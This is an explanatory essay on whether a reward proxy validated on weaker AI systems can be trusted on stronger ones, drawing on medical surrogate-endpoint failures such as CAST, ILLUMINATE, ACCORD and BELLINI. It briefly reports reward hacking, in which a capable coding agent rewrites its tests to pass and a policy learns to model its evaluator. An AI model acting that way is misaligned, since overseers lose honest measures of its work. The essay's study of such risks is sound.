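# When Validating a Reward Proxy on Weak AI Systems Justifies Trusting It on Stronger Ones

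## Reward proxies, surrogate endpoints and the question of transfer

A proxy is a measure that people use in place of something they care about but cannot easily observe. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives the examples of test scores for education and GDP for welfare. AI developers likewise use scores to train systems and to choose between versions of them. The score may come from a suite of software tests, a second AI system that acts as judge, or a statistical model of human preferences. Any such score is a *reward proxy* when it stands in for the *true outcome*, which is what the developers want, such as working code, sound advice or safe conduct.

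Careful developers check a reward proxy against the true outcome before they rely on it, but they can only run the check on the systems they have at the time. They often go on to use the proxy to steer a stronger system, and so have to infer that it will work there too. Medical researchers have made this kind of inference for decades, sometimes with terrible results. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016), a glossary entry from two US health agencies, describes three drugs that suppressed abnormal heartbeats after a heart attack but markedly raised mortality.

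### How a score steers an AI system

Given a prompt, a language model assigns probabilities to possible answers and draws one, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Researchers therefore treat the model as a *policy*, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines as a probability distribution over outputs y given an input x, written π(y | x). Training makes some outputs more probable and others less.

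Ideally a person would judge every output that training produces. But training samples responses in such numbers that live human judgement costs too much, as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets around the cost in three steps, which Lambert sets out. Developers start with a model that can follow a user's request. They then collect comparisons in which people pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and fit a *reward model* to those choices. The reward model is usually a language model altered to return a single number r(x, y). The standard fit, named after Bradley and Terry, adjusts r until the formula

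P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

predicts the recorded choices as well as it can. Finally an algorithm draws outputs from the policy, scores them with the reward model and shifts the policy towards the high scorers, many times over. It usually maximises the average score minus a penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. A small β lets the policy move further.

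*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes two other common sources of reward: an AI judge in place of the human raters, and a program that checks the output, such as a unit test or a checker of mathematical answers. Both of these lose information, as does a reward model. A reward model reduces many people's differing values to one number, an AI judge has its own blind spots, and a program that checks only the final answer gives a sound derivation and a lucky guess the same score.

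A system can also use a proxy without training the policy on it. In *best-of-n* sampling, the system draws n outputs from the policy and returns the one with the highest proxy score. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly the proxy score determines which outputs or policies are selected. It increases with a larger n, more training steps or a smaller β.

Selection is especially demanding on a proxy because it uses the proxy only at the top of the proxy's own ranking. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026), which studies models that stand in for laboratory experiments, shows that even a proxy with no bias on average overestimates the winner among N candidates, because the winner ranks first partly on merit and partly through a lucky error in its score. The overestimate can grow in proportion to √(ln N), which increases slowly but without limit.

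### The medical counterpart

A *surrogate endpoint* is a measure that a clinical trial uses in place of how patients feel, function or survive. *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*, guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, gives the example of blood pressure as a surrogate for stroke. Strokes can take a very long time to study, but many trials with a range of drugs have shown that lowering systolic blood pressure lowers the risk of stroke, so a new trial can measure blood pressure instead and finish sooner with fewer patients. Under US law, a surrogate endpoint can be either "known to predict clinical benefit" or only "reasonably likely" to do so, in the wording reproduced in the FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*.

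The FDA approved 45 percent of new drugs between 2010 and 2012 based on a surrogate endpoint. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that 20 to 78 percent of trials use a surrogate as their primary outcome, depending on the disease and the definition. One trial it describes measured blood pressure two months after patients entered, although the investigators cared about stroke, heart disease and death. Such a trial is cheap and quick, but Manyara and colleagues warn that small samples and short follow-up also make harms harder to detect.

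In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) applies the statistics of surrogate endpoints to companies that build products on language models. A change to the system, such as a new prompt, further training or a different underlying model, corresponds to the drug, and a comparison of the policy with and without the change corresponds to the trial. A single output corresponds to the patient, the proxy score to the laboratory measure, and the true outcome to survival. Schultzberg's running example is a customer-support agent. An automated judge decides whether each sampled reply resolves the customer's ticket correctly, but the company wants the problem to stay solved, with no hand-off to a human and no further contact from the customer within seven days.

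The comparison is weak in one respect. A policy produces the outputs that the proxy scores, and training repeatedly revises the policy to raise that score, whereas a drug does not change in response to the blood test. Wang and colleagues add that a capable policy may learn to model its evaluator as something distinct from the task.

### Weak in which respect?

Calling the tested system "weaker" can mean that it was less capable, was under less optimisation pressure, or worked on easier tasks.

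A policy's capability is what it can do, including the ways it can find to score well. Suppose developers score a coding agent by a suite of tests. An agent that cannot find the test files can pass only by writing working code. A more skilled agent might rewrite the tests, which Wang and colleagues list as a known exploit. The same suite would then be a good proxy for the weaker agent but a bad one for the stronger agent.

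Optimisation pressure can rise while the model stays the same size. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using AI judges to provide the reward. As a stand-in for the true outcome, they used Elo ratings from a larger judge that they had trained on Reddit votes. In one comparison, the policies and the reward judges all had 4 billion parameters, and the judges reasoned before giving a verdict. With a judge trained for the task, the policy peaked at 803 points and then fell to 501 by training step 460. With an off-the-shelf judge, the policy was at 542 at that step. A developer comparing the best policy from each judge would have chosen the trained judge, but comparing the policies at step 460 would have favoured the off-the-shelf one. The two comparisons differ only in how long the policies were trained. The larger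 judge is itself a proxy, so its ratings may also misjudge the stories.

Task difficulty matters because a judge has to be able to tell good work from bad. A judge of customer support replies may assess those about forgotten passwords almost perfectly, yet barely be able to tell whether a reply about a disputed invoice is right. Testing the judge only on password tickets would not reveal this weakness.

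A new flagship model usually brings all three changes at once, while a validation experiment may vary only some of them. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports an encouraging case. The researchers calibrated a reward on answers from four other models, froze it, and used it to train a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They then compared the reward with the answer key on all 25,600 answers produced in each training run. The average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the true average for all 100 training steps, so the policy did not learn to exploit the reward. At every level of difficulty, the reward also ranked right answers above wrong ones more often than a rival judge did. The proxy therefore remained reliable under a new policy, some optimisation pressure and a range of difficulty. The experiment did not test a step up in model size, because at least two of the four models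 used for calibration were several times larger than the one being trained.

### Trusted to do what?

"Trust" can also mean several things. At a minimum, the proxy must get the *direction* of a change right, so that a version with a higher score than the current one really is better. A stricter standard is that the proxy *ranks* several policies correctly. A still stricter one is that the *level* of the score is correct, so that 80 percent means that 80 percent of tickets stay solved.

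Made-up numbers for the support agent show how a judge can get one of these right and the others wrong. The current version resolves 50 percent of tickets, but the judge's estimate is 60 percent. A new prompt raises the true rate to 58 percent and the estimate to 70, while a new model raises them to 54 and 80. The estimates have the right direction, since both changes improve on the current version, but the wrong ranking, since the new prompt is better than the new model. Their levels are also too high, by 10, 12 and 26 points.

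We should expect uneven errors like these from a judge with systematic biases. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), which separates ranking from levels in much the same way, points out that AI judges often reward long and elaborate replies regardless of quality. If all policies were equally wordy, this bias would raise every score equally and preserve the ranking, but it distorts comparisons when one policy is wordier than another. Levels are even easier to get wrong. Landesberg and Narayan used data from one policy to fit a curve that converts judge scores into expected quality, with GPT-5's judgments standing in for the true outcome, and then applied the curve to four other policies. It gave sound averages for three of them but overstated the average quality of the fourth, which was built to be unhelpful, by 0.31.

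How much a developer needs to trust a proxy depends on the decision. To choose between two candidate models, the developer needs the proxy to rank them correctly. A rule that allows release only if fewer than one reply in a thousand is dangerous requires an accurate estimate of the rate of dangerous replies, and a proxy that ranks models perfectly can still get that rate wrong.

### Four levels of evidence

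People who call a proxy "validated" may have very different evidence in mind. Schultzberg distinguishes four levels, which the table illustrates with a school that uses test marks as a proxy for learning.

| Level | What the evidence compares | Usual evidence in AI | The school's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single outputs | One output with another | An AI judge's verdicts agree with human verdicts | The marks on individual essays agree with an experienced teacher's opinion of them |
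| Systems | One model with another | A benchmark ranks models as human users do | Schools with higher average marks are also the ones that inspectors rate higher |
| Units within one trial | Users inside a single experiment | Proxy and true outcome, both measured on the same users | In a trial of one new textbook, each pupil's mark captures everything the book did for that pupil's later skill |
| Effects across interventions | One system change with another | A record of past changes, with the effect of each on proxy and on true outcome | Over twenty past reforms, those that raised marks more also raised later skill more |

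Agreement on single outputs is a form of *individual-level association*. The relation between effects across many interventions is *trial-level association*. Schultzberg argues that a decision to release a change without a live experiment requires trial-level association, because the decision depends on what the change will do. Most published checks of AI judges cover only single outputs or systems. Schultzberg also proves that a proxy can meet the strict textbook condition within every trial yet carry no information about effects across trials, and that a proxy can fail the condition within trials yet be informative about effects across them.

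The same benchmark score can be good evidence for one use of a reward proxy and poor evidence for another. *R-Align* (2026) compares two reward models that score within one point of each other on three standard benchmarks of single-output judgement. When each was used to train a policy, the reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy collapsed in quality on tests that included science, code and instruction-following. The benchmark scores did not predict this. However, *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark of the same general type, predicts well how a reward model will do in best-of-n sampling. For RLHF training, the paper reports that it also matters whether the reward model and the policy descend from the same family of models.

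### The question of transfer

A little algebra makes the problem exact. Write S(π) for the average proxy score under a policy π and Y(π) for the average true outcome, both on the same scale, and call G(π) = Y(π) − S(π) the gap. For a tested policy π₀ and a stronger policy π₁,

Y(π₁) − Y(π₀) = [S(π₁) − S(π₀)] + [G(π₁) − G(π₀)].

The true gain is the gain in score plus the change in the gap. When the score rises, the proxy is right about the direction only if the gap falls by less than the score rose. In the support example, the new model raised the judge's score by 20 points while the gap fell by 16, so the true gain was 4. The same equation applies to ranking two new versions, with those versions in place of π₀ and π₁. From the new prompt to the new model, the score rises by 10 but the gap falls by 14, so the true value falls by 4 and the proxy ranks them in the wrong order. A correction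 learned on π₀ gives the true level under π₁ only if the gap is the same under both.

Developers can measure S(π₀), Y(π₀) and S(π₁), but not G(π₁), which would make the proxy unnecessary. They therefore need to know what must hold for the gap under a stronger policy to stay within the limits that direction, ranking or level requires, given evidence about the proxy and the true outcome under tested policies. Statisticians say that a relation *transports* when it still holds in a new setting. A high correlation under π₀ does not establish transport. *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a conference talk, makes this objection to the usual analyses, arguing that correlation leaves open whether gains in the surrogate will keep improving the target as optimisation pressure rises.

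More data from π₀ makes the estimate of G(π₀) more precise, but it doesn't improve the estimate of G(π₁) unless some assumption connects the two. Schultzberg assumes that the past changes and the next one are independent draws from a single population of changes, an *intervention class*, with one relation between effects on the proxy and effects on the true outcome. Schultzberg calls this the strongest assumption in the paper. It is easy to believe when the next change is the two-hundredth small revision to a prompt, but much harder when it is a move to a model more capable than any in the record, because that change may belong to a class that nobody has sampled.

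## Drugs that improved a surrogate and raised mortality, and surrogates that held up

Drug developers face the same uncertainty about whether a proxy will transfer when a drug works by a new mechanism, or when doctors push a familiar measure further than before. In four well-known randomised trials, the surrogate improved as investigators had hoped, but more patients died in the treated group. Statisticians use the term *surrogate paradox* for cases where an intervention improves a surrogate that normally goes with a better outcome, but the outcome gets worse. The four cases differ a good deal in how well researchers had tested the surrogate beforehand and in how certain the increase in deaths is.

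### CAST: suppressing irregular heartbeats

People who have survived a heart attack often have extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Those with many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors in the 1980s prescribed drugs to suppress the beats. Hundreds of thousands of patients a year received these drugs, according to *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, 2020). Beta blockers, an older class of drugs, offered some support for this practice because they lowered mortality after a heart attack. But *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a summary of the trial's background, notes that it was unclear whether they did so by suppressing extra beats or in some other way.

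CAST tested three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine. Its design favoured the surrogate, because investigators first tried the drugs on each recruit and randomised only those whose extra beats a drug had suppressed. By the surrogate's standard, then, treatment had worked for every patient in the comparison. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) states that 1,727 of 2,309 recruits (75 percent) went on to receive either active treatment or a placebo.

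After ten months on average, 63 of 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3 percent), against 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5 percent), according to NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991). Arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo, while other heart problems killed 17 and 5. The investigators continued with moricizine in a second trial, seeking patients at higher risk of serious arrhythmia and allowing a higher dose. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that they stopped this trial too, because too many patients died of heart problems in their first two weeks on the drug and a long-term benefit looked unlikely.

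Pratt and Moye (1990), in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, point out that before the trial, pharmaceutical databases covered more than 3,000 patients on encainide or flecainide and gave no indication that the drugs raised mortality. A death from heart disease is unremarkable in a heart patient, so the excess deaths became apparent only through comparison with a placebo group.

The investigators did not know how the drugs killed people. Akiyama, Pawitan and colleagues (1991) offered a partial explanation in *Increased risk of death and cardiac arrest from encainide and flecainide*. They split the patients by whether their heart attack had left a Q wave, a particular mark on the electrocardiogram. During the initial phase, the drugs suppressed extra beats about equally well in both groups, yet they multiplied the risk of death or cardiac arrest by 8.7 in patients without a Q wave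 and by only 1.7 in patients with one. *The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy* takes this as evidence that the danger arises more when the drug is combined with a fresh shortage of blood to the heart muscle than when it is combined with an old scar. This is plausible, but the figure of 8.7 is uncertain because it depends on a death-or-arrest rate of just 1.0 percent among untreated patients without a Q wave, which probably means two or three people. Among patients on the drugs, the rates were similar, at 8.7 percent without a Q wave and 7.8 percent with one.

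Doctors can also over-generalise from a failure. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) argues that they extended CAST's result from heart-attack survivors to people with quite different heart conditions, without direct evidence. The result also did not hold for every drug that suppresses arrhythmia. In one later trial, amiodarone reduced deaths from arrhythmia by 35 percent, but total mortality did not differ. In another, it reduced arrhythmic deaths and resuscitations together by 49 percent, and total mortality was 21 percent lower, a difference that could have been chance. Suppressing arrhythmia was therefore accompanied by a large rise in deaths with drugs like encainide and by no clear change with amiodarone.

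### ILLUMINATE: raising "good" cholesterol

People with more HDL cholesterol in their blood have fewer heart attacks. Torcetrapib raises HDL by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles and into others. A cardiologist told MDedge that CETP blockers raise HDL by 50 to 100 percent, far more than niacin, the next best drug, and called them the most promising HDL-raising drugs.

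The ILLUMINATE trial randomised 15,067 people at high cardiovascular risk to take either atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol-lowering drug, or atorvastatin plus torcetrapib. After a year, HDL in the torcetrapib group had risen by 72 percent and LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, had fallen by 25 percent, so both surrogates had improved. The trial was then stopped after an interim analysis. Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007) reports 82 deaths with torcetrapib and 51 without. In the published analysis, the *hazard ratio* for death, which compares death rates in the two groups over time, was 1.58, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.14 to 2.19. Heart attacks, strokes and similar events were also 25 percent more frequent with torcetrapib.

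Torcetrapib raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg, but this does not fit the pattern of deaths. According to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010), patients with larger rises in blood pressure had lower mortality than patients with smaller ones. Another possible cause is that the drug increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt and lose potassium. Deaths were more common among treated patients whose potassium had fallen by more than the median. However, the investigators found this only in a post hoc analysis and could not exclude harm from blocking CETP itself.

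ILLUMINATE did not separate the question of whether torcetrapib was toxic from the question of whether raising HDL does any good. Trials of other drugs in the same class help to do so. *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease*, by Lincoff, Nicholls and colleagues, tested a second CETP inhibitor. The drug improved the lipid measures, but 12.9 percent of patients on evacetrapib had a cardiovascular event, against 12.8 percent on placebo. A third, anacetrapib, reduced major coronary events from 11.8 to 10.8 percent in the REVEAL trial of about 30,000 patients. That is roughly the reduction expected from its effect on harmful cholesterol alone, so doubling HDL appears to have added nothing. It seems likely, then, that torcetrapib had some toxicity of its own. But raising HDL in this way probably also does little good, because torcetrapib's toxicity does not explain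 why evacetrapib failed to help, or why, as Medical Xpress reports, torcetrapib had no effect on the build-up of fatty deposits in the arteries.

### ACCORD: pushing blood sugar further down

ACCORD tested a lower blood sugar target, whereas the other three trials each tested a new drug. Doctors could use any approved diabetes drugs to reach the target. In AI terms, ACCORD increased optimisation pressure without adding new tools.

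The surrogate was HbA1c, the percentage of haemoglobin with sugar attached, which reflects average blood sugar over the previous few months. In observational studies of people with diabetes, each extra percentage point is associated with a 15 to 20 percent higher cardiovascular risk. In *Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes*, Gerstein, Miller and colleagues (2008) studied 10,251 patients with an average age of 62, all of whom had cardiovascular disease or were at raised risk of it. They randomised the patients to an HbA1c target below 6.0 percent or a standard target of 7.0 to 7.9. After a year, median HbA1c was 6.4 percent in the intensive group and 7.5 in the standard group. After 3.5 years, 257 patients in the intensive group had died, against 203 in the standard group, and the investigators ended the intensive treatment. The hazard ratio was 1.22, with a confidence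 interval from 1.01 to 1.46, so the evidence of harm is much weaker than in CAST.

Nobody has established why they died. Dangerously low blood sugar and large weight gain were both more common under intensive treatment, and either could have contributed. However, Riddle, Ambrosius and colleagues (2010), in *Epidemiologic Relationships Between A1C and All-Cause Mortality*, found that within the intensive group, each additional percentage point of HbA1c went with a 66 percent higher risk of death. The excess deaths occurred among patients whose HbA1c stayed above 7 percent despite the effort to lower it. An analyst who looked only at the intensive group would have concluded that HbA1c was a good surrogate, and might have recommended even more intensive treatment. Riddle and colleagues warn that they planned these analyses after treatment had begun, and that other differences between patients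 could have influenced the results. Perhaps patients who did not respond to several drugs were sicker to begin with.

Similar trials did not repeat the result. ADVANCE aimed for an HbA1c below 6.5 percent, and *Hypoglycaemia, Abnormal Lipids, and Cardiovascular Disease among Chinese with Type 2 Diabetes* reports that severe low blood sugar became more common but mortality stayed about the same. *Follow-up of glycemic control and cardiovascular outcomes in type 2 diabetes* reports that the intensive group in a trial of US veterans had fewer major cardiovascular events over nearly ten years, with a hazard ratio of 0.83. In ACCORD itself, *Nine-Year Effects of 3.7 Years of Intensive Glycemic Control on Cardiovascular Outcomes* (2016) found that total deaths no longer differed between the groups, though cardiovascular deaths were still 20 percent more frequent after intensive treatment.

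The average effect may hide opposite effects on different patients. *Heterogeneous treatment effects of intensive glycemic control on major adverse cardiovascular events* combined data from ACCORD and the veterans' trial and sorted patients into eight subgroups. Intensive control was associated with fewer cardiovascular events in subgroups containing 34 percent of patients, and with more events in subgroups containing another 34 percent. Searching many possible subgroups can turn up patterns by chance, but these at least had the same direction in both trials.

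### BELLINI: a surrogate with a good record

The evidence for using extra heartbeats and HDL as surrogates was little more than correlation. BELLINI matters more for AI because its surrogate had already worked for earlier interventions, which is the sort of test developers would like a reward proxy to pass.

Multiple myeloma is a cancer of the plasma cells in the bone marrow. Trials of myeloma drugs commonly measure *progression-free survival*, the time until the cancer worsens or the patient dies. In a trial published in 2005, bortezomib, which stops cells from breaking down unwanted proteins, delayed progression and raised one-year survival from 66 to 80 percent. Lenalidomide, which belongs to a different class and acts partly through the immune system, also delayed progression and lengthened life. Delayed progression therefore appeared to predict longer survival regardless of how a drug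 worked.

Venetoclax treats myeloma in a new way, by blocking BCL-2, a protein that keeps some cancer cells from dying. The BELLINI trial enrolled 291 patients whose myeloma had returned or resisted earlier treatment. All received bortezomib and a steroid, and 194 also received venetoclax while 97 received a placebo. In the first results, reported in The ASCO Post's *EHA 2019*, the venetoclax group did better on every measure of the cancer. Median progression-free survival was 22.4 months with venetoclax and 11.5 without. More patients responded (82 percent against 68), and sensitive tests detected no cancer in 13 percent of patients against 1 percent. But 40 patients in the venetoclax group (21 percent) had died, compared with 11 in the placebo group (11 percent).

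The abstract reproduced by the French Institut National du Cancer (2019) attributes most of the increase in mortality to infections, reporting eight fatal infections during treatment with venetoclax and none with placebo. Those infections cannot explain the whole increase. At the placebo group's death rate, about 22 venetoclax patients would have died, so there were about 18 extra deaths, and the eight fatal infections account for fewer than half of them. The ASCO Post also reports that most deaths in the trial were due to the cancer itself. The disease may have been harder to treat when it came back after venetoclax, but the trial did not establish that.

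Longer follow-up has made the harm less certain. *Venetoclax or placebo in combination with bortezomib and dexamethasone* (Kumar, Harrison and colleagues, 2025) reports the final analysis after a median of 45.6 months. Progression-free survival was still about twice as long with venetoclax, at 23.4 months against 11.4. The hazard ratio for death had fallen to 1.19, with a confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.77. By then 40 percent of the venetoclax group and 37 percent of the placebo group had died, according to AJMC (2025). BELLINI therefore shows that doubling progression-free survival brought no visible gain in survival, and that patients on the drug died at nearly twice the rate early on. It does not prove that venetoclax shortens lives over four years. Kumar and colleagues advise against using venetoclax in the general population of patients with relapsed myeloma. It may still help some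 of them, since AJMC notes that the delay in progression was greatest in patients whose cancer made a lot of BCL-2.

### Viral load, LDL cholesterol and blood pressure

Some surrogates have done much better, and HIV viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, is probably the best of them. HIV causes AIDS by multiplying and destroying immune cells, and antiviral drugs work by stopping it from multiplying. In 1997 a trial called ACTG 320 tested adding indinavir, from the then-new class of protease inhibitors, to two older drugs in 1,156 patients. The three drugs suppressed the virus much more strongly than the two alone. Six percent of patients on three drugs developed AIDS or died, compared with 11 percent on two, and deaths alone fell from 3.1 to 1.4 percent. The FDA soon began to approve HIV drugs based on viral load. Later classes, including drugs that stop the virus from inserting its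 genes into human cells, also suppressed it, and patients on modern combinations live far longer than untreated patients did.

Viral load does not measure side effects, however. Stavudine suppressed HIV well but damaged nerves and disfigured patients by redistributing their body fat, and the World Health Organization told countries in 2009 to phase it out. The count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, was a worse surrogate, even though it predicts illness about as well as anything a doctor can measure. In two trials with about 5,800 patients in total, interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein, raised the CD4 count but did not prevent death or the infections that define AIDS. Antivirals raise the count by removing the virus, whereas interleukin-2 raised it by making cells multiply, and the additional cells do not seem to have protected patients.

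LDL cholesterol has a longer record across different drugs. *Association Between Lowering LDL-C and Cardiovascular Risk Reduction Among Different Therapeutic Interventions* (Silverman, Ference and colleagues, 2016) combined 49 trials with 312,175 participants. For each fall of 1 mmol/L in LDL, statins reduced major vascular events by 23 percent, and other treatments that also make the liver take up more LDL reduced them by 25 percent. This agreement is impressive because the other treatments included a diet, a gut operation and two kinds of drug. PCSK9 inhibitors, a newer class that also increases this uptake, later cut LDL by 59 percent in a trial of 27,564 patients, and heart attacks and strokes fell again.

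Deaths did not fall during the roughly two years of that last trial, so LDL is a good surrogate for heart attacks but a less certain one for survival in a short trial. Its reliability also depends on how a treatment lowers it. Torcetrapib lowered LDL by a quarter, but cardiovascular events rose by a quarter. In a trial of 2,763 women with heart disease, hormone therapy lowered LDL by 11 percent, yet heart attacks and coronary deaths numbered 172 with treatment and 176 with placebo.

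Blood pressure is similar. *Blood pressure lowering for prevention of cardiovascular disease and death* (Ettehad, Emdin et al., 2016) pooled 123 trials with 613,815 participants and found that a 10 mm Hg fall in systolic pressure cut strokes by 27 percent and deaths by 13 percent. But the class of drug still mattered. Beta blockers prevented fewer strokes than other drugs. In the ALLHAT trial, patients on doxazosin developed heart failure at twice the rate of patients on a diuretic, although their systolic pressure was only 2 or 3 mm Hg higher. Judged by blood pressure alone, the two drugs would have looked nearly equivalent.

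### What the failures and successes had in common

The table compares the seven main surrogates by whether the surrogate lies on the causal path from disease to outcome, whether the drug worked by a new mechanism, and how many classes of treatment already had outcome data.

| Surrogate | On the path to the outcome? | Did the new treatment act by a new route? | Earlier classes with outcome data |
|---|---|---|---|
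| Extra heartbeats (CAST) | Doubtful; they may only mark a damaged heart | Yes | One, beta blockers, which may have helped for other reasons |
| HDL cholesterol (ILLUMINATE) | Probably not | Yes | Two, niacin and fibrates, which also changed other blood fats |
| HbA1c (ACCORD) | Yes for damage to small blood vessels; unclear for death | No; the same drugs, used harder | Several, but with few deaths to analyse |
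| Progression-free survival (BELLINI) | Yes | Yes | At least two |
| HIV viral load | Yes | New drug targets, but always by stopping the virus from multiplying | At least two when the FDA began to rely on it |
| LDL cholesterol | Yes | Usually not; most successes increased the liver's uptake of LDL | Several |
| Blood pressure | Yes | Often | Several, with differences between them |

The successful surrogates are all on the causal path to the outcome, but so is progression-free survival, which failed in BELLINI. Myeloma kills people, and venetoclax slowed it, but the drug also had other effects, and any benefit from slowing the cancer was too small to outweigh them. The first column is also easier to fill in with hindsight. In 2005 many cardiologists would have put HDL on the causal path to heart disease, and some could have proposed a mechanism.

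Drugs that worked by a new route did not always fail. Protease inhibitors attacked HIV at a point that earlier drugs had not targeted, and patients lived longer. In the reliable cases, the drugs acted at different points but shared a final step. Every class of HIV drug ultimately stops the virus from multiplying, and the LDL treatments that Silverman and colleagues found to give consistent results all ultimately work through the same uptake of LDL by the liver. Interleukin-2 and torcetrapib changed the familiar measures by other means. So a surrogate's success across several drug classes is stronger evidence about the next drug if that drug shares the final step than if it only produces the same test result.

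DeMets and colleagues go further and warn that a surrogate may not carry over even to another drug in the same class, since each drug can have its own unintended effects. Torcetrapib and evacetrapib, for example, both raised HDL by blocking the same protein, but only torcetrapib clearly raised mortality. A surrogate's record across many classes can show how large such effects usually are compared with the benefit, but it cannot rule out unintended effects from the next drug. Bortezomib and lenalidomide provide only two examples for that comparison.

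A surrogate can also fail by missing a benefit. DeMets and colleagues discuss checkpoint inhibitors, cancer drugs that remove restraints on the immune system. Across 24 randomised trials, effects on progression-free survival had a correlation of only 0.42 (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.81) with effects on overall survival. DeMets and colleagues suggest these drugs can keep restraining a tumour long after the period the surrogate captures. Developers who relied on progression-free survival and its record with chemotherapy might have abandoned a drug that saves lives.

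### How often surrogates fail

CAST and ILLUMINATE are famous because so many people expected the drugs to work, so they are a poor guide to how often surrogates fail. Systematic reviews are better, though they count different things. Kim and Prasad (2015), in *Cancer Drugs Approved on the Basis of a Surrogate End Point and Subsequent Overall Survival*, followed up 36 approvals that the FDA had based on a surrogate between 2008 and 2012. After a median of 4.4 years, later trials had shown longer survival for 5 of the approvals and no such gain for 18. The effect on survival was still unknown for the other 13. Of the 23 approvals with known results, about one in five had been shown to improve survival.

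The other 18 approvals did not necessarily harm anyone. A trial may be too small to detect a modest gain in survival, and patients in the control group often receive the new drug once their cancer worsens, which shrinks the difference between the groups. Some of the drugs may also have made patients feel better. Drugs that improve a surrogate but raise mortality appear to be much rarer than drugs that improve a surrogate without improving survival, but there is no good estimate of how much rarer.

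Another way to count is by trial-level association. In *The Strength of Association Between Surrogate End Points and Survival in Oncology* (2015), Prasad, Kim and colleagues gathered 65 trial-level correlations with survival from published analyses in cancer. They classed 52 percent as low, meaning 0.7 or below, and 23 percent as high. Outside cancer, researchers have done little of this checking. In *Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments* (2024), Wallach, Yoon and colleagues looked for meta-analyses supporting 37 surrogates on the FDA's list for chronic diseases and found none for 22 of them.

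HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, illustrates the trouble with such counts. Baechle, Scherler and colleagues (2022), in *Is HbA1c a valid surrogate for mortality in type 2 diabetes?*, note that the FDA approved diabetes drugs between 2003 and 2012 on the basis of 26 trials, all of which used HbA1c as their main measure. They collected 346 comparisons from 205 randomised trials and found a correlation of −0.01 between the effect on HbA1c and the effect on mortality. But the trials lasted a median of 26 weeks and recorded 361 deaths, about one per comparison. Estimates that noisy would produce a correlation near zero even if lower blood sugar did save lives in the long run.

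Baechle and colleagues acknowledge the short follow-up. They also discuss a meta-analysis of larger trials with cardiovascular outcomes, in which bigger reductions in HbA1c went with fewer cardiovascular events (correlation 0.88). They doubt that the reductions caused the benefit, partly because those trials encouraged doctors to adjust patients' other glucose-lowering drugs. The disagreement is over whether to rely on many short trials with hardly any deaths or a few long trials of drugs that have several effects. Whichever evidence is used, nobody can look up a general failure rate for surrogates and apply it to the next drug.

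### Survival data in cancer trials

Cancer regulators have responded by asking for survival data even when a trial's main measure is something else. BELLINI was one reason. In March 2019 the FDA warned doctors about the deaths in that trial and halted enrolment in other trials of venetoclax for myeloma. Another reason was the PI3K inhibitors, which treat slow-growing blood cancers by blocking a growth signal. Several of these drugs delayed progression in randomised trials but appeared to worsen survival, and toxicity was a leading suspected cause. In April 2022 the FDA's outside advisers voted that future approvals of these drugs should rest on randomised data, because a trial without a control group could not have exposed the problem.

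The agency's draft guidance *Approaches to Assessment of Overall Survival in Oncology Clinical Trials* (2025) recommends that sponsors of randomised cancer trials collect survival data and plan in advance how they will check it for harm, whether or not survival is the main endpoint. Checking for harm is easier than proving a benefit, because the sponsor only has to rule out a rise in deaths above some tolerable size. But it can still take more patients than a trial designed around a surrogate will enrol. BELLINI had more than enough patients to establish the drug's effect on progression, but its final survival data are compatible with anything from a 20 percent lower death rate to a 77 percent higher one.

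## What agreement on individual cases can show

Investigators did not know that the surrogates in CAST and BELLINI were misleading until they counted deaths. Patients' records seem a natural place to check a surrogate's reliability beforehand, since one trial can supply thousands. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, set out the best-known standard for judging surrogates from such records. It requires far more than correlation, and it applies to AI almost unchanged, with policies in place of treatments and outputs in place of patients.

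### Prentice's definition

A clinical trial usually tests the *null hypothesis* that the treatments being compared have the same effects. Prentice calls a measure a surrogate only if a test of this hypothesis on the measure is also a valid test of it on the true outcome. A drug must therefore affect the outcome if and only if it affects the surrogate, but the definition does not specify how large the effect on the outcome is.

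To make the definition usable, Prentice turned it into conditions that data can test. Let Z be the treatment a patient receives, S the patient's surrogate value and Y the true outcome, which is 1 if the event of interest happens and 0 if it does not. The main condition is

P(Y = 1 | S, Z) = P(Y = 1 | S).

In words, patients with the same surrogate value have the same chance of the outcome whichever treatment they received. The surrogate must also predict the outcome, meaning that P(Y = 1 | S) varies with S.

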